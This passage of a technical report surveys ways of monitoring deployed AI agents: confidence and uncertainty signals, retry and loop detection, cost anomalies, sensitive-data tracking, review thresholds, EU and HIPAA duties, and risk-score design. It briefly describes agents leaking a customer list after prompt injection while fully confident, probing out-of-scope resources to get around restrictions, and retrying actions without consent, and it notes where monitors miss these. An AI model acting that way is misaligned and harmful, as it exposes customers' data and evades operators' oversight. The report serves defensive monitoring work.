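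The closest comparison between RUPA and stated confidence is for Qwen3.5-27B on TerminalBench. RUPA's AUROC was 0.594 on complete runs, while Li and colleagues got 0.655 from stated confidence halfway through and 0.851 at the end. The agents ran on different software, so the results are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to prefer RUPA's graph to asking the agent how confident it is. On τ²-bench, however, a preliminary test by Ma and colleagues found that stated confidence from the same model was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.485 for airline tasks and 0.523 for retail, whereas RUPA averaged 0.677 over the benchmark.

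Li and colleagues also found that a signal from outside the agent could help partway through a run. They had another model, GLM-5.1, read GLM-4.7's partial BrowseComp runs and look for patterns such as repeated unsuccessful searches. Halfway through, GLM-5.1's assessment had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for GLM-4.7's stated confidence. At the end, stated confidence was better, at 0.933 compared with 0.806.

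### Hard tasks and failing runs

A high AUROC can come from recognising hard tasks rather than failing runs. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the same score.

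The researchers analysed large collections of repeated attempts, mostly at programming tasks. In the usual AUROC calculation, over 99.9% of the comparisons were between different tasks or different models. When they compared successful attempts only with failed attempts by the same model at the same task, early monitors had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. Probes of the model's activations did no better, averaging 0.509 and 0.513 for two models, although *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activations predict failure before behaviour does. Signals tended to be stronger later in a run and for weaker models.

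They also found a flaw in measuring a run's progress as a percentage. The halfway point can't be known until the run ends, so using it gives the monitor information about the run's final length, which is related to failure. One monitor's AUROC was 0.630 when it read the first 25% of each run, and 0.566 when it read a similar but fixed number of steps. The halfway scores in *Last Step Matters* use percentages and mix different tasks, so a live monitor might do even worse than those scores.

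In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That range applies when the goal is to save computing costs. A shop that wants to prevent a $5,000 mistake could accept a weaker signal, since wrongly stopping a good run costs it much less.

Estimating a task's difficulty before a run starts is still useful. With a budget of two million tokens, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use led to 162 solved tasks, compared with 53 when taking them in order. The refund shop could similarly send the hardest kinds of dispute straight to a person.

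Training can improve an agent's stated confidence, but mostly in the same way. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent at each step with 1 − (c − Y)², where c is its stated confidence and Y is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent maximizes its average reward by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.79, while stating 100% gives 0.70.

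On ALFWorld, this training reduced the agent's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent's confidence at its first step predicted which tasks it would fail, but was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task. In related experiments on recorded runs, the training also made token entropy misleading, because in two of the three environments the model's word choices were most certain on steps from failed runs.

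### Confident mistakes and harmful instructions

Uncertainty measures miss errors the model makes confidently. In the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, the two agents' average confidence in their action was about 85% at the step where they first went wrong. Only 10% and 8% of their runs with an error eventually succeeded. Sampling more answers doesn't solve this, because a model that has misread a returns policy may give the same wrong answer eight times, which yields a semantic entropy of zero.

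High uncertainty can also be a false alarm. Oh and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot tell from high uncertainty at one step whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several good options. Uncertainty relates only to the chance of a mistake, not to how serious it would be, so two runs with the same chance of failure can need different responses.

A more basic limit is that these studies define failure as a wrong answer or an unfinished task, so an AUROC of 0.85 is not evidence that a monitor can detect harm. If the refund agent falls for a prompt injection and sends out the customer list, it may have no uncertainty about which file to attach or which address to use. It could give every token a high probability, state 99% confidence and choose the same action in all eight samples, because the run would be going well by the agent's own measure of success.

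## What do resource spikes and repeated failures show?

An agent that emails the customer list to a stranger may show little uncertainty at any step, but it still has to send the data, and the network log records how much. Operators already meter most of what an agent uses, for billing or to keep their machines running, so these signals are easy to collect, but they are harder to interpret. An agent that uses ten times the usual number of tokens in a run could be stuck, under attack or working through an unusually complicated dispute.

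### What rises, and why

A monitor can measure an agent's tokens, spending, run time, call rate, memory use and outgoing data. It can also count failed calls, retries (new attempts at a failed call) and repeated states, where the agent makes a call it has already made and gets the same result. Several processes raise these numbers in different combinations.

| Process | What rises | What helps to recognise it |
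|---|---|---|
| Reasoning loop | Tokens, money, run time, repeated states | The same call keeps returning the same result |
| Retry storm | Call rate, failed calls, retries | Most failures involve one service |
| Failure spreading between agents | Tokens and failed calls in several agents | The rise follows the order in which agents pass on work |
| Large legitimate task | Tokens, run time, memory | New results keep arriving |
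| Misuse of the agent's access | Outgoing data, call rate, computing time | New destinations, or more records than the task needs, often without errors |

As with policy violations, repeated attempts can inflate a count of failed calls. In tests of *LEANGUARD*, a guard that blocks unauthorised calls, one small model made 271 blocked calls for only 141 distinct actions. When the guard explained what was missing, blocked calls fell by 47% to 144, but distinct forbidden actions fell by only 26% to 104, so both counts are worth recording.

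### When retries help and when they multiply

Retrying makes sense if the fault is temporary. *ChromaFlow* (2026) points out that if a file path is wrong, another attempt costs money and changes nothing. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested a rule that automatically retried a coding agent's failed calls up to twice. The rule did not significantly change task success under any of the faults tested. When the agent's workspace had a temporary fault, the agent recovered in all 102 runs without the rule. When the workspace was lost late in the run, none of the 101 runs with automatic retries completed another successful operation after the first one. A monitor should therefore check error messages as well as count errors.

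Retries can also multiply when several layers of software each have their own limit. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which examines the software around a model, describes a system that tries a request three times in each of six rounds, or 18 times in all. For a chain of d services that each allow n retries, *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on how much the traffic at the last service grows:

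growth ≤ [(1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p)]^d

where p is the chance that an attempt fails. With three retries and three services, a failure rate of 5% adds at most 17% to the traffic. A rate of 50% can multiply the traffic by 6.6, and if every attempt fails, the limit is 4³ = 64 times. The extra traffic builds queues, which slow the service further and can turn a partial fault into an outage. The agent with the most failed calls may thus have nothing wrong with it.

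Even a single retry can do harm, because a payment that timed out may still have gone through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) found that agents that simply retried after such unclear failures often repeated actions that had already succeeded. According to *RetryBench* (2026), a retry is justified only if the evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without effect, or if the service guarantees that a second request with the same identifying key will not repeat the action. For the refund agent, one retried payment without such a key deserves more attention than ten retried lookups.

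A customer's permission for an action may not cover a retry. Yu and colleagues describe an airline agent whose booking failed because of a formatting error after the customer had confirmed it. The agent tried again without asking, and the researchers' rule checker blocked the retry because it could differ from what the customer had approved.

### How many failures are too many?

Some failures are normal. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by Datadog, a monitoring company, in which 5% of recorded model calls returned errors. An agent that makes 40 calls an hour at that rate averages two failed calls an hour. If failures are independent and the rate is steady, the number in an hour follows a Poisson distribution:

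P(k failures) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, with λ = 2

The chance of eight or more is

1 − e⁻² (1 + 2 + 2²/2! + … + 2⁷/7!) ≈ 0.0011

For a single agent, a threshold of eight gives one false alert about every 38 days. But 1,000 agents run for a total of 24,000 agent-hours a day, so they produce about 26 false alerts a day. Raising the threshold to ten would reduce this to about one a day.

Clustered failures cause many more false alerts. Suppose the agent's software retries every failed call once and the retry always fails too. The average is still two failed calls an hour, but they now come in pairs, so the average is one original failure an hour. Four original failures in an hour reach the threshold of eight failed calls, and the probability of four or more is 0.019. The same 1,000 agents would then cause about 456 false alerts a day.

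One remedy is to count failure episodes. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* defines an episode as running from the first failure until an answer arrives. With one episode an hour on average, a threshold of six episodes gives about 14 false alerts a day. This estimate still assumes that agents fail independently. If the payment service goes down, hundreds of agents may pass the threshold within minutes. The monitor should group their alerts by service so that someone investigates one fault instead of hundreds.

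A threshold on hourly counts is also slow to detect small, lasting changes. If the average rises from two failures an hour to three, the agent reaches eight failures in an hour only about once every three and a half days. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is more suitable for detecting such changes.

### Cost thresholds and task types

Once an agent has a baseline, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* advises operators to set warnings at two standard deviations from the average and critical alerts at three. It also suggests starting thresholds for specific problems:

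- tokens at five times the session average, for reasoning loops
- tool calls at three times the baseline rate
- stored memory that doubles in an hour
- costs at twice the historical average, for workflows with several agents.

Alerts traced to a particular agent go to its developers, and alerts about shared infrastructure go to the operations team. A separate check on the bill catches slow increases in spending.

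AWS offers these multiples as a starting point and gives no error rates for them. A fixed multiple affects quiet and busy agents very differently. If hourly tool calls follow a Poisson distribution, an agent that averages two will make six or more in 1.7% of hours by chance. An agent that averages 60 would practically never reach 180 by chance, so the same threefold threshold could miss a serious rise.

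An average over all runs also doesn't show differences between tasks. Suppose 90% of the refund agent's runs are quick refunds that use 3,000 tokens and 10% are disputes that use 60,000. The average is 8,700, so a limit of five times the average is 43,500. This limit flags every ordinary dispute but misses a quick refund that uses 30,000 tokens, ten times its normal amount. Dividing each run's tokens by the usual number for its task type fixes both errors.

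Measurements of real agents show that resource use varies widely by task. In *AgentStop* (2026), a failed coding run used nearly nine times as much energy as a failed run on web questions. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured peak memory of 99 GB for answering questions from a local document collection, 13 GB for web search and at most 156 MB for coding tools.

Even within one task type, normal resource use can look alarming. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded a coding agent's resource use every second across 144 runs of software tasks. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB depending on the task. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 15.4 times its average and fell back within seconds. Most large bursts came while the agent was using a tool, for example to run tests, so a monitor should compare memory use with the usual level for the command being run.

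### Telling a loop from progress

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop by both the action and its result. A step is a repeat if the agent made the same call earlier in the run, ignoring differences in formatting, and got an identical result. In one run, an agent had to count groups of servers on a grid. It searched three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found, so each search returned the same coordinates. The second and third searches count as repeats.

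An agent can repeat an action and still be making progress, so the result of each attempt matters. A coding agent may run the same tests after every edit and find nine failures, then four, then none. In the *AgentCgroup* recordings, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in succession in 28 of 33 tasks (85%) with one model and 108 of 111 (97%) with another. A rule that flagged such repetition without checking the results would flag all of these tasks. Some of the repetition was probably wasteful, since one sequence reached 56 attempts, but the command alone can't show which attempts were.

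Matching results exactly causes both false alarms and missed loops. If the refund agent checks a slow payment until its status changes from "pending" to "complete", the rule flags the agent for waiting. If every error message contains a new request number, no two results match and the rule misses a real loop. A monitor can reduce these errors by removing such numbers and allowing repeated status checks. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, flags a loop only after the same action has returned the same result four times in a row. This avoids some false alarms, but such a rule misses an agent that alternates between two useless calls.

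Chen and colleagues found that, on average across six models, 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without loops. How strongly a loop signals failure depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in 48% of its looping runs and 12% of the others, while the much weaker Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of its looping runs and 68% of the others.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops. The share of tasks with a loop fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and the agent needed about a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. For this model, loops seem to be mostly a symptom of a failing run rather than its cause. Similar training raised the larger Qwen3-32B's success rate from 37.7% to 44.8%, so loops may have caused more of that model's failures.

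A change in the agent's software can also change how often it loops. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could read its full history and in 57.3% when it worked from summaries of older steps. An operator who starts summarising to save tokens would therefore need a new baseline for loops.

### Overruns and early warnings

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed reports of agents exceeding their budgets, from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. A wider catalogue of 110 entries also includes missing safeguards and feature requests. Retry loops are its largest group, with 27 entries. Khan searched specifically for budget problems, so the catalogue does not show how common they are. Two raters agreed only moderately on the causes.

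In eleven of the entries, an agent handed work to several others. If these agents draw on one budget at the same time, each can check the balance before the others have recorded their spending. In Khan's test, spending exceeded the limit in all 30 trials with this pattern, but never with a properly locked counter. Each agent's spending may look normal, so the monitor also has to track the total.

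Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops without an effective limit and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. In one project, the software calls the model again whenever the model requests a web search, and adds each exchange to the text the model reads on the next call. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 55,000 tokens over ten rounds but about 5 million over 100. An attacker can exploit such a flaw with a document or request that keeps the agent searching. Other projects are also at risk, because inspecting code cannot reveal an agent that stays within its program's limits but makes no progress.

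Live warnings can catch many failing runs early enough to save computation. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a system of three agents on 165 GAIA tasks. A monitor warned of repeated actions, searches that found nothing new, tool errors and shrinking budgets. It flagged 56 of the 67 failed runs (84% recall) and 27 of the 98 runs that produced a usable answer (a 28% false-positive rate). On average, the flagged runs that failed used 58% of their tokens after the first warning.

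If only 1% of runs failed, the precision of these warnings would be about 3%. That might be acceptable if a warning prompts the agent to try another search, but not if it stops the run. In one run, the system reached a well-supported answer despite three failed attempts to execute code. In a sample of 30 "usable" answers, however, only 12 were correct, so some of the 27 apparent false alarms may have pointed to real problems.

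### Requiring approval for persistence

An agent that keeps trying after repeated failures can be a safety concern as well as an expense, because it may start looking for ways around its restrictions. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a rule that suspends an agent until a person approves its next action. The rule applies when the agent has failed more than 12 times in a row on the task, has used more than 2 million reasoning tokens in total, and has tried at least once to reach something outside the task's scope. They present the rule as an illustration and have not tested it.

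If 5% of calls fail independently, 13 failures in a row would almost never happen by chance. But if any success resets the count, an agent that mixes failed attempts with easy lookups may never reach 13. A long-serving agent, meanwhile, will eventually pass the 2 million token total and remain above it. Because the rule requires all three conditions, an agent could probe a forbidden server after its first failure without needing approval. A shop would probably do better with separate limits, such as approval after two failed payments or any out-of-scope attempt, and a looser limit on failed lookups.

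### Cheap failures and expensive successes

Many failures use no extra resources, such as the $400 kettle refund or the silent failures on τ-bench, where the agent often stopped too early. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs were 13% to 83% longer on average than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. But one agent's failures on a single benchmark took anywhere from 11 to 715 steps, and its shortest success took 28, so a limit on run length would miss the quick failures.

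Hard tasks can legitimately use a lot of resources, so the apparent link between resource use and failure depends on which runs are compared. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents on the same 500 tasks. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of those tasks.

| Comparison | Result | Source |
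|---|---|---|
| Same agent, different tasks | Failed runs were 14% to 112% longer, for all 19 agents | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
| Same task, different agents | Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps, failed ones 39.6 | Mehtiyev and Assunção |
| Same model and task, repeated runs | Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off | Bai and colleagues |

Task difficulty confounds the first comparison, since agents take more steps on harder tasks whether or not they succeed. In the second, better agents may take more steps because they do more reading and testing. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that length alone should not be used as a failure signal. The third comparison avoids both problems and suggests that using more resources on a given task often achieves little. The runs that used more resources also viewed and edited the same files more often, which makes repetition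 a more informative signal than total resource use.

A fair budget is hard to set in advance. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive run on a task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, but could cost up to 30 times as much. Experts' estimates of difficulty helped only a little, as 6.7% of the tasks they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The models' own predictions were consistently too low and correlated with actual use at 0.39 at most. A shop that cuts off every expensive run would therefore stop some of its agent's best work on difficult disputes. If the agent could extend its budget by producing new evidence, the limit would mainly stop runs that have stalled.

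## How does exposure to a regulated domain change the risk?

Exposure to a regulated domain makes an agent's mistakes more harmful, but it is not evidence of misbehaviour, because many agents handle health records, payments, credit decisions or legal advice as part of their ordinary work. Suppose a customer returns a kettle two months late and attaches a hospital letter to explain the delay. The refund agent handles health data when it opens the letter, but it has done nothing wrong. If it then forwards the whole message to the kettle's manufacturer, it discloses a medical condition as well as the complaint about the kettle.

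Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, name finance, healthcare, legal services and human resources as fields where unsafe behaviour can have serious consequences. In finance, one reason is that an agent's output can take effect immediately. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a payment instruction changes people's rights and obligations, whereas a trading signal can be wrong without moving any money.

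### Labels on data and tools

The simplest way to observe exposure is to label data and tools before the run. If the shop labels its payment tool "financial" and its folder of medical letters "health", any call to either counts as exposure. These labels are easy to apply, but they don't cover a hospital letter that arrives in the general inbox.

The software also has to enforce the labels correctly. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2026, customers reported that it was using emails labelled confidential, despite company policies against this. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft traced the problem to a code error that affected correctly labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. A count of blocked attempts would not have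 revealed this, so operators should plant labelled test documents in every location the agent can reach.

### Recognising sensitive content

Classifiers can find sensitive content that nobody has labelled. Some look for patterns, such as the nine digits of a US Social Security number, and others use a language model. Presidio, an open-source tool, relies mostly on patterns. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested it on 1,773 annotated documents, and it found 97% of the ones that contained a Social Security number. Google's tool found 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%.

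*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) found that Presidio did far worse on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Its recall on the most sensitive details, such as health, religion and criminal offences, was 7%, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This is compatible with Presidio's better result because Social Security numbers, unlike diagnoses, have a fixed format.

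Measured recall also depends on how the test data is labeled. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a small detector and measured its recall of Social Security numbers on a public benchmark. For the same outputs, recall was 92% by their own labels and 24% by the benchmark's original ones. The original labels often counted numbers that had no context, such as one labeled a passport number in a sentence that never mentions a passport. Two language-model judges agreed with Hsu and Berlin's labels in only about 70% of the disputed cases they checked, so neither set is clearly right.

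Hsu and Berlin allowed each category of data a false-positive rate of 0.1% on real chatbot conversations. Together, the 12 categories could falsely flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

People don't fully agree on how sensitive a detail is. When Vats and colleagues had annotators check the sensitivity levels, raw agreement was 90.5%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was only 0.25.

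### Following data through later steps

A classifier may miss the hospital letter once the agent has reworded it as "the customer was unavailable for medical reasons". Information-flow control avoids this problem by labelling the data at its source and keeping that label attached through every later step. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the approach to a 1976 paper by Denning.

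*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that can label data with the set of people allowed to read it. When the agent combines two sources, only people allowed to read both may read the result. Suppose the customer and the refund team may read the hospital letter, while the refund team and the manufacturer may read the order record. Only the refund team may then read an email based on both, so the system would stop the agent from sending it to the manufacturer.

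*SPA* (2026) states the general rule that a step is at least as confidential as its most sensitive input. An input counts even if it only affects a decision. If the agent pays a refund because of the letter, the payment inherits the letter's label even though it contains none of the letter's words.

The drawback is that once the model has read the letter, everything it writes afterwards inherits the letter's restrictive label, even an email about delivery times. FIDES reduces this spread by storing sensitive results outside the model's context and giving the model only a reference to them. A separate model without tools can answer narrow questions about the contents, such as whether the letter covers the return period. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in the AgentDojo benchmark. Hiding sensitive results lowered task completion by 6.3% when the policy checks were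 off.

Preventing every possible leak is different from detecting an actual one. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, content from a labelled source reached or influenced a sensitive action. They compared FIDES with their own tracker, NeuroTaint, which looks for similar meaning as well as matching words. If NeuroTaint finds neither, it asks a language model whether the agent would have acted the same way without the source.

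| Tracker | Flows detected, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 108 (54%) | 106 (53%) |
| NeuroTaint | 187 (94%) | 16 (8%) |

FIDES raised an alarm about equally often whether or not anything had flowed. Leaving out the four frameworks where it raised no alarms barely improves this, with alarm rates of 68% when something had flowed and 66% when nothing had. FIDES performs poorly here partly because it treats any path from a source to an action as a risk, which makes sense for prevention but produces many false alerts in a monitor.

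NeuroTaint was tested on its creators' own benchmark, where the labels marked untrusted content rather than confidential data. Most of the flows it missed involved content that the agent had reworded several times or retrieved from memory in a later session. If only 1% of runs contained a real flow, about 11% of its alerts would be correct. It also analyzes each run after it ends, which is too late to stop an email from being sent.

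Checks outside the model can act sooner. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) label personal records by owner and check every attempt to write or share. Against one type of attack, this cut the proportion of items leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best alternative defence.

Besides showing exposure, tracking can provide evidence of a mistake. *AgentRaft* (2026) flags data that an agent passes on when the user didn't ask it to and the task doesn't require it. The manufacturer needs the order number and a description of the fault, so sending those is fine, but sending the hospital letter would raise a flag.

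### When is a review worth its cost?

Exposure matters for monitoring because it changes how suspicious a run must be before someone should look at it. If a review costs c and prevents a harm of cost C that has probability p, it is worthwhile when

p × C > c, or equivalently p > c/C

With a $10 review, the threshold is 10% for a $100 harm and 0.02% for a $50,000 harm.

The monitor discussed earlier flags 1,089 of 100,000 runs, including 90 of the 100 bad ones. A random run has a 0.1% chance of being bad, compared with 8.3% for a flagged run and 0.01% for an unflagged run. The table shows the expected loss per run.

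| Cost of the harm | Random run | Flagged run | Unflagged run |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $0.10 | $8.26 | $0.01 |
| $1,000 | $1 | $83 | $0.10 |
| $50,000 | $50 | $4,132 | $5 |

If a bad run costs $100, even the flagged runs are not quite worth a $10 review. At $1,000, the shop should review only the flagged runs. At $50,000, a shop without a monitor should review every run, because the expected loss of $50 per run exceeds the $10 review cost. The monitor's main benefit at that level is showing which runs the shop can skip. Reviewing the 98,911 unflagged runs would cost about $989,000 and prevent ten harms costing $500,000 in total.

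These figures assume that a review always prevents the harm. If reviewers catch only half of the bad runs they read, the thresholds double to 20% and 0.04%. More disruptive responses also need higher thresholds. If taking the agent offline costs $1,000, doing so to prevent a $50,000 harm is worthwhile only when the probability of harm is above 2%. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) similarly reserves taking an agent offline for large or persistent deviations and uses human review for moderate ones, so that most false alarms lead to a cheap, reversible response.

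The rule needs a real probability, which many monitors don't provide. *Hardening x402* (2026) notes that Presidio's confidence scores are heuristic weights, so a score of 0.85 does not mean an 85% chance. Very low thresholds are also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the harm rate in a group of runs is below 0.02%, the shop would need about 15,000 runs with no harm.

Expected cost also leaves out several things that matter in regulated domains. It treats a certain loss of $500 and a 1% chance of losing $50,000 as equal, although the larger loss could close a small shop. It ignores whether the harm can be undone. The shop can correct a mistaken refund, but it can't reverse the disclosure of a diagnosis to the manufacturer. The customer bears most of that harm, so a shop that counts only its own losses will review too little. If an agent refuses someone credit because of their ethnicity,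 the size of the loan does not measure the wrong. In these cases, a fixed requirement, such as human approval before any disclosure of health data, is safer than a monetary threshold.

### Testing a materiality score

Banks already rank their statistical models by materiality, meaning roughly how much harm an error could do, and test the most material ones most thoroughly. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a similar score for agents:

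R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

I is the potential impact, from 1 to 10. A is the degree of autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the weights for the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights range from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, which requires the most testing. Agents that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3.

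If the shop gives its refund agent an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 4, and the agent has two read-only tools and two irreversible ones (payment and email), then T is 11 and R is 7.2 + 4.4 = 11.6. That puts it in Tier 3, which requires only checks on its outputs.

Multiplying by A assumes that autonomy level 4 is twice as risky as level 2, but the levels are only ranked descriptions. At level 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes, and at level 4, people see only the exceptions. An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 2 has a product of 20, which ranks it below an agent with impact 5 and autonomy 5, whose product is 25. Renumbering the autonomy levels as 1, 3, 3.5, 4 and 5 keeps their order but raises the first agent's product to 30, which reverses the ranking. The impact and autonomy scales also overlap, since the description of impact 10 already specifies that no person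 confirms the action.

Adding tools can raise an agent's tier, although Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that the number of tools alone never can. They show only that tools add at most 8 points, which is less than 15.2. For example, an agent with impact 10, autonomy 2 and one irreversible tool scores 14.0, which puts it in Tier 3. Adding seven read-only tools raises its score to 15.4, which puts it in Tier 2.

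The score also does little to distinguish regulated data from other data. Reading internal data has a weight of 0.5 and the suggested impact for pure retrieval is 1, so an agent that reads patient records could get the same score as one that reads stock levels. Narayanan and Nagaraj have applied the score only to 17 simulated agents. The score would have a clearer meaning if A were the measured share of errors that nobody corrects in time and I were an estimated loss in dollars, because their product would then be the expected loss from an error.

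### Legal duties to monitor and report

The law requires some monitoring regardless of whether it is worth the cost. The EU AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness and AI in many medical devices. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to monitor them and keep the logs under the deployers' control for at least six months.

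The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly.

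Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A monitor's alert could start the reporting period once someone reads it and recognises an incident. Providers already subject to equivalent reporting rules have a narrower duty.

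The July amendment kept Article 73's start date of 2 August 2026 but postponed other rules, including those that classify systems as high-risk. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

In the United States, the Security Rule under the health privacy law HIPAA applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. It requires them to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information, and to regularly review records such as audit logs. These duties cover an agent in the same way as any other software. The refund shop would normally fall outside HIPAA, even when it receives a hospital letter, but EU data protection law gives health data special protection even when a shop holds it.

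### The privacy cost of recording more

Better monitoring often requires more detailed records. NeuroTaint reads the full log, including the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning and its memory. Cheng and colleagues also want operators to record intermediate outputs, input sources and human decisions. If the refund agent opens the hospital letter, such a log may contain a second copy that engineers and reviewers can read, even though they have no part in the refund. If the shop uses another company's language model to judge the agent's runs, that company receives the letter too.

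Recording less makes some problems harder to detect. Zavrak's detectors, for example, did much worse with metadata alone than with the content of tool calls. Redacting the log is a compromise, but a redaction tool that misses 30% of documents with Social Security numbers will leave the numbers it missed in the log.

EU data protection law also requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, so it is hard to justify keeping every message indefinitely in case it becomes useful for monitoring. A shop could delete the text of messages after a few weeks, unless a case is under review, and keep tool names, amounts and data labels for longer. It could still check refund limits and count payments on an order, but it could no longer search old conversations for a kind of attack it learned about later.

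## How are several signals combined into one risk score?

A shop may monitor its refund agent with several kinds of signal. A risk score combines them into one number, so the monitor can rank the runs for reviewers and compare each run with one threshold. The rule for combining the signals can greatly affect how many attacks the monitor finds. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) combined the same signals in several ways to detect attacks on a simulated company network. With at most ten false alerts a day, adding the signals up found 2% of the attacks, while the best hand-set rule found 49%.

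### Four signals under different rules

Suppose the monitor computes four signals for each run, each from 0 to 1. In run A, the refund agent made a slightly unusual number of payments (0.3), didn't open the refund policy (0.4) and was uncertain about the amount (0.5), but sent no customer records by email (0). In run B, the agent emailed the customer list to a stranger, so the email signal is 1 and the other three are 0.

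| Rule | Formula | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Σ wᵢsᵢ | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | max sᵢ | 0.50 | 1 |
| Noisy-OR | 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ) | 0.79 | 1 |
| Logistic regression, example weights | 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢsᵢ)) | 0.07 | 0.95 |

The weighted sum ranks the runs in the wrong order. A signal of 1.0 with a weight of 0.25 contributes 0.25, less than three moderate signals together. The shop could give the leak signal a larger weight, but the weights add up to 1, so at most one signal can have a weight above 0.5. If the alert threshold is 0.5, the other signals can't trigger an alert on their own, however serious the problems they detect.

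The maximum avoids this, but it ignores corroboration. Three signals of 0.5 get the same score as one.

Noisy-OR takes both into account. For run A, it gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.79. If each signal is the chance of a separate problem and the problems are independent, this is the chance that at least one of them is real. But a normal reading never lowers the score, so weak signals can add up to a high score in long or busy runs, as when twenty signals of 0.1 give 0.88.

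A classifier such as logistic regression learns its weights from labelled runs. The example in the table uses b = −5, weights of 2 for the first three signals and a weight of 8 for the leak. These weights don't have to add to 1, so a single signal can be decisive. The output is an estimated probability, and if it is well calibrated, an operator can compare it with the cost-based threshold described earlier. The main difficulty is finding enough labelled bad runs.

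Operators can also add a hard override to the score, so that a severe violation raises an alert regardless of the other signals. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a chain of checks in which each check can tighten a decision but never relax it, so a reassuring result at one stage cannot cancel a block at another. The underlying rule adds up estimates of behavioural drift, unequal treatment of groups and risky sequences of actions, and permits an action only if the evidence of the agent's competence exceeds that total by a margin. Marín and Chaudhary leave empirical evaluation to later work.

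False alarms accumulate in such a chain. If ten independent checks each block 1% of good actions, together they block nearly 10%. Overrides therefore suit rules that good runs almost never break.

### How long should a signal count?

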